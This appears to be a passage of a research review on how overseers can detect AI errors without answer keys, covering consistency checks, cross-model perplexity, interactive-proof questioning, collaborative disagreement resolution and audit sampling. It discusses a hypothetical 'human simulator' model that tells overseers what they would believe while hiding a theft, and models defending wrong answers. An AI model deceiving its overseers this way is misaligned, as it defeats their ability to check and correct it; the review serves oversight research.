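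Some expertise seems to protect people from bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people recruited online followed wrong AI suggestions about tutoring decisions more often than tutors did. None of Mishra and colleagues' participants were car dealers, but those who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. Neither experiment tested whether experts notice when several samples give the same bad reason.

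### Three ways to display agreement

An interface can show several full answers, highlight where they conflict, or give a single agreement score. None of these studies compared all three on the same questions.

Full answers have the most evidence behind them. They let a reader compare reasons, but they take longer to read, and people may just count how many answers agree. Forcing a disagreement can also lower accuracy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims using either one AI explanation or a pair arguing opposite sides. The pair helped when the single explanation was wrong. When the single explanation was right, the pair lowered people's accuracy from 87% to 73%, because they had to choose between two convincing arguments. Overall, people shown the pair were not significantly more accurate than those shown only retrieved passages.

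Highlighting conflicts between samples could direct a reader to the claim she needs to check without making her read every sample in full. Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both recommend highlighting, but neither group tested it. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people follow wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting within the text had no detectable effect. This is indirect evidence that the form of a display matters, because the highlighting accompanied an AI's suggestion and did not mark conflicts between samples. *RELIC* (2023) describes an interface that uses agreement between samples to help people check a text. Ten people tried it on a biography, which is enough to find usability problems but not to measure how many errors it helps people catch.

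Highlighting conflicts also leaves an error unmarked when the model's answers are consistent with each other. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, so that users aren't reassured by agreement. But users who learn how the interface works will realise that the assessments agree when it shows nothing extra.

Lee and colleagues propose a score based on the share of outputs that give the same answer. Such a score is quick to read, but it doesn't show the reasons, and a reader could easily mistake "100% agreement" for a 100% chance of being right. A developer with enough graded questions could instead display how often answers with that level of agreement have been wrong. For GPT-4.1 on the science questions, the label on a high-agreement answer would be "wrong about half the time".

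## Checking models on questions nobody can grade

Some questions have no answer key, so an overseer can't calculate such an error rate for them. Nobody can look up the result of an election that hasn't happened, and no human player can reliably correct a chess program that beats every grandmaster. The overseer can still compare a model's answers to related questions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they are consistent.

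### Contradictions without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built tests on this principle. The tester looks for inputs x whose relation P guarantees some relation Q between their correct answers y, even though nobody knows those answers:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

If the model's own answers break Q, it has made a mistake somewhere. The table gives one check from each of three fields.

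| Field and model | What must hold | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Leela Chess Zero | Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning | 0.6% of 200,000 positions shifted by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win) |
| Forecasting, GPT-4 | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 10.9% of 175 pairs were off by more than 20 percentage points |
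| Bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo | A worse criminal record never turns a refusal into a release | 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%) |

These models are old, but the chess result still matters because Leela plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's chance of winning by up to 69%. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately looked for positions where Leela failed found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

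Passing such checks is much weaker evidence. A chess program that rated every position a draw would always pass the rotation check, and a forecaster that gave every event a 50% chance would always pass the negation check. Fluri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo did fairly well on bail because each case had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule. Applying a simple rule consistently doesn't make the resulting bail decisions legally sound.

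### Later tests of forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) covers more rules of probability and scores each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, a trader can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way. Forecasters' scores on some of these checks correlated strongly with their accuracy. The scores can therefore help someone choose between forecasters, but they don't identify which of a forecaster's predictions are wrong.

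According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), substantial violations remained even in models that reason at length. It also cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, in which training a model on the outcomes of real events reduced violations even though the training did not reward consistency.

Evidence on more recent models is mixed. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on consistency checks within a single event, such as whether they rated bitcoin at least as likely to pass $200,000 as $220,000. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says that forecasters are usually incoherent because users ask them about each event separately. Its example is a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Both may be right if models contradict themselves less when they see related outcomes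 together.

The result also depends on how the tester gets a probability from the model. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's violation of the negation rule was 0.293 when the probability came from the model's first token, but 0.122 when the model stated it in words.

### Falsehoods that fit together

The main objection to consistency checks is that a false account can be coherent. If a model's answers always follow the false rule that adding any gas makes air heavier, its answers about water vapour, methane and carbon dioxide will never contradict each other.

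Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a more worrying case in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Developers train the AI to answer questions about the vault by rewarding answers that people judge correct. They hope it will learn to report what it knows, but it might instead learn to predict what a person watching the camera would conclude, which the report calls a human simulator. Both strategies earn the same reward as long as people judge correctly. If a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

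Follow-up questions won't necessarily expose the model. When asked whether anyone has entered the vault or touched the camera, it gives the answers a careful observer would believe, and these are about as consistent with each other as the observer's own beliefs.

One reply is that falsehoods become harder to maintain as questions multiply. Fluri and colleagues suggest using consistency tests to detect dishonest models, assuming that it is easier for a model to be consistent when it tells the truth. They didn't test this assumption, but the humid air question shows how it could hold. If a model says humid air is heavier than dry air, an overseer can ask it what water and nitrogen molecules weigh, and whether equal volumes of gas hold equal numbers of molecules. Correct answers to all of these would contradict its original claim. To stay consistent, the model would have to answer one of them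 falsely, and a false weight for nitrogen would then conflict with any calculation about ammonia.

If each question had an independent 5% chance of exposing a contradiction, 20 questions would expose at least one 64% of the time, and 60 questions would do so 95% of the time. That assumption is plausible for a model that makes up each answer separately, but not for a human simulator, whose answers all come from one picture of the world that a person could hold. Asking a human simulator more questions helps only if the overseer can compare its answers with something other than her own beliefs.

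Developers can also improve a model's results on one check without making it more coherent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for the negation rule, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes's rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A.

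### Asking a different model

Resampling can't expose an error that a model makes every time, but a different model may give a different answer. How much this helps depends on how often models share their errors, and the published figures seem to conflict:

- Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.
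- Zhang and colleagues, in their study of financial questions, found 159 items on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong. They calculate that this is 3.54 times the number expected by chance.
- Ding looked at science questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Haiku 4.5 on 10 out of 15, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 out of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 out of 12. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce matches on 27% to 38% of such questions. The overlap with Opus could still be due to chance.

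These figures measure different things. Suppose two models each make consistent errors on 50 out of 1,000 questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would share 2.5 on average. Sharing 3.54 times as many would mean about nine shared errors, or 18% of each model's total. Overlap can therefore be several times the chance level even when most errors are not shared, and the 9.6% may be well above chance. Ding's figures count only the questions that both models missed, so they don't depend on how many such questions there were.

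The kind of question matters too. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, which have many possible wrong answers, while Ding's questions had only three wrong options each. Strong models also tend to miss the same questions, because the ones they still get wrong are hard for all of them or have a faulty answer key. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions that Ding compared. On one of the six, the listed answer was B and every model answered D.

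The overlap in the financial study is probably larger than 3.54 times chance. The two models had 4,264 items in common, and the number of shared errors expected by chance was 45. That corresponds to an error rate of about 10% for each model, so the 45 seems to include errors of every kind, whereas the 159 observed shared errors include only consistent ones. Each model made consistent errors on a little over 5% of items overall. At that rate, each would have made about 225 consistent errors on the common items, and chance would produce about 12 shared ones. The 159 would then be about 70% of each model's consistent errors. This is a rough estimate, partly because the same question appears several times with different changes.

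Comparing two models' answers could flag up to 90% of the first model's consistent errors if the second repeats only 10% of them, but at most 30% if it repeats 70%. An overseer who moves to a new field doesn't know what proportion of these errors the models have in common there, so she shouldn't treat agreement between different companies' models as independent confirmation.

### Choosing and using a second model

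Tan and colleagues detect errors with a classifier trained on the internal activity of a second model as it reads the first one's answer. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a classifier that used only Qwen's own activity had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a small Qwen model raised this to 0.836, and a small Llama model raised it to 0.845. The best result, 0.879, came from adding Llama-3.1-70B, which is larger and from a different family. Training the classifier requires answers that somebody has already graded.

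Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid the need for graded answers. Their method has a second model read the first one's answer and measures how improbable the second model finds it. If the answer to question x has T tokens, and the second model gives the tth token a probability of pₜ after reading x and the earlier tokens, the score is

$$\text{CMP}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

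CMP stands for cross-model perplexity. If the first model's answer is the single token "heavier" and the second model gives that token a 2% probability, the score is 50. If the answer is "lighter" and the second model gives it a 90% probability, the score is 1.1. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong, even if the first model gave it a very high probability.

On MMLU, CMP averaged an AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be much more accurate than the first. On trivia questions, a more accurate second model helped, and the method failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B read the answers of Mistral-7B, which was about equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty.

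The main advantage of CMP is that reading an answer requires much less computing than writing one. When computing is less limited, having the second model answer the question itself and checking whether the answers match is often better. For pairs of models that differed in accuracy by more than five percentage points, this method scored 0.90 on school mathematics, compared with 0.62 for CMP, although the two were almost equal on MMLU. Gorbett and Jana used only small models and never had a less accurate model check a more accurate one, as anyone checking the best available model would have to do.

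### Questioning as an interactive proof

An overseer can also question a model about the parts of its answer she can check. In computer science, a weak verifier in an interactive proof tests a powerful prover's claim by asking a series of questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this procedure to a person who may make mistakes.

In their example, a model outputs a conference schedule with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for instance that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. She picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once it has passed enough checks.

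The procedure has two error rates, the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. Let a be the lowest chance that a model with a true claim supplies an adequate answer. If these are the same for each of n checks, then

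$$P(\text{accept a false claim})\le\bigl(1-c(1-q)\bigr)^n$$

$$P(\text{reject a true claim})\le 1-(ac)^n$$

More checks make the first error less likely but the second more likely, because each check is another chance for the model or the person to make a mistake.

In one worked example, a model multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers). To check the result without redoing the multiplication, a person multiplies it by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies the same column by the two original matrices in turn, and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so q is 0.5. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assume that a is 0.99, and their figures for five checks imply that c is about 0.9915. The table also uses these values for other numbers of checks.

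| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 10.6% |

If the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones, she must run exactly five checks. Redoing the whole multiplication would miss the first target, because she would get it right only 93.8% of the time and might accept a wrong product in the other 6.2%. These figures for human reliability are assumptions, and if the full multiplication were somewhat easier, redoing it would meet both targets.

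The method is far less practical for a schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict. A random check finds the conflict only one time in 100. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. She would almost certainly make a mistake in 332 checks, and might then reject a good schedule. Checking all 100 requirements twice would take less work.

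The limit on false acceptances holds no matter how dishonest the model is, because the organiser chooses the checks at random and compares the answers with records the model can't change, so a human simulator couldn't pass just by being coherent. But the overseer needs checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and nobody has a complete list of requirements for a medical diagnosis or an economic forecast. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc acknowledge that their procedure doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

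They also report simulations in which one model questioned another without the prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku's questions no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, possibly because it knew too little to ask useful questions. In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of these defences.

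### Letting two models settle a conflict

When two models disagree, the overseer may not know enough to choose between them. In a debate, each model defends its own answer and a judge picks the winner, so a persuasive model can win with a false answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the models work together instead. In each of up to five rounds, both models identify the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

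The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly. The judges were much weaker models, which averaged about 20% accuracy without help.

| What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Resolution was clearly better than debate. But the more accurate model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself, so an overseer who knew which model that was could have done slightly better by always following it.

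The judges also contributed very little. The models reached a consensus in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted it in 605 out of 607. When the models converged on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always followed them. One model had started with the right answer on every question, so in these cases the discussion turned a disagreement that was a useful warning into a false consensus. An overseer should keep the original answers and still treat the question as a disagreement. The method also assumes that the models are honest, and it doesn't help when both start with the same wrong answer.

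### A review procedure

An overseer with limited time can combine these methods as follows:

1. For each question, collect several samples, answers to paraphrases and logically related questions, and an answer from a different family of models.
2. Inspect the questions on which any of these conflict.
3. Audit a random share of the questions on which everything agrees.
4. Report the estimated error rate among the answers she accepts.

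The financial study gives realistic numbers for a simple version that uses only changes to the question. Scaled to 10,000 answers, its results look like this:

| | Answers | Wrong | Answers checked per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low consistency | 1,026 | 346 | 3 |
| High consistency | 8,974 | 524 | 17 |

Checking inconsistent answers therefore finds almost six times as many errors per answer as checking consistent ones. If the overseer corrects all 346 errors in the inconsistent answers and accepts the other answers, 524 errors remain.

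To estimate that number, she draws 300 of the consistent answers at random and has them graded as carefully as possible. If 18 are wrong, she estimates an error rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8% to 9.3%. After correcting those 18, she should report that about 520 of the accepted answers are probably still wrong, with a plausible range of 325 to 815. Even if the audit had found no errors, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or about 90 wrong answers.

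Zhang and colleagues recommend grading a small sample like this before relying on consistency in a new field. They also propose that evaluators publish the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that are consistent, and how often those errors are identical every time. A small audit can be enough to show that an overseer shouldn't rely on agreement to accept answers. With GPT-4.1 on graduate science questions, auditing 50 high-agreement answers would turn up about 24 errors.

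A second model could move some of the 524 errors into the group she inspects. If it repeated 70% of them, it would expose at most 157. It would also disagree with some correct answers, and inspecting those would take time, so she should try it on the audited sample first.

The audit requires someone to grade answers that nobody could grade when the model gave them. For forecasts, she can wait for the events. For some other questions, she can pay for an experiment, or for several experts to work through the problem without seeing the model's answer. She can't rely on whether an answer looks right to her, because a human simulator would pass that audit every time. If she has no better method, she can audit similar questions with known answers, but she has to assume that the model is wrong equally often on the questions that matter to her. If she has no reason to believe that, she should report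 the error rate as unknown.
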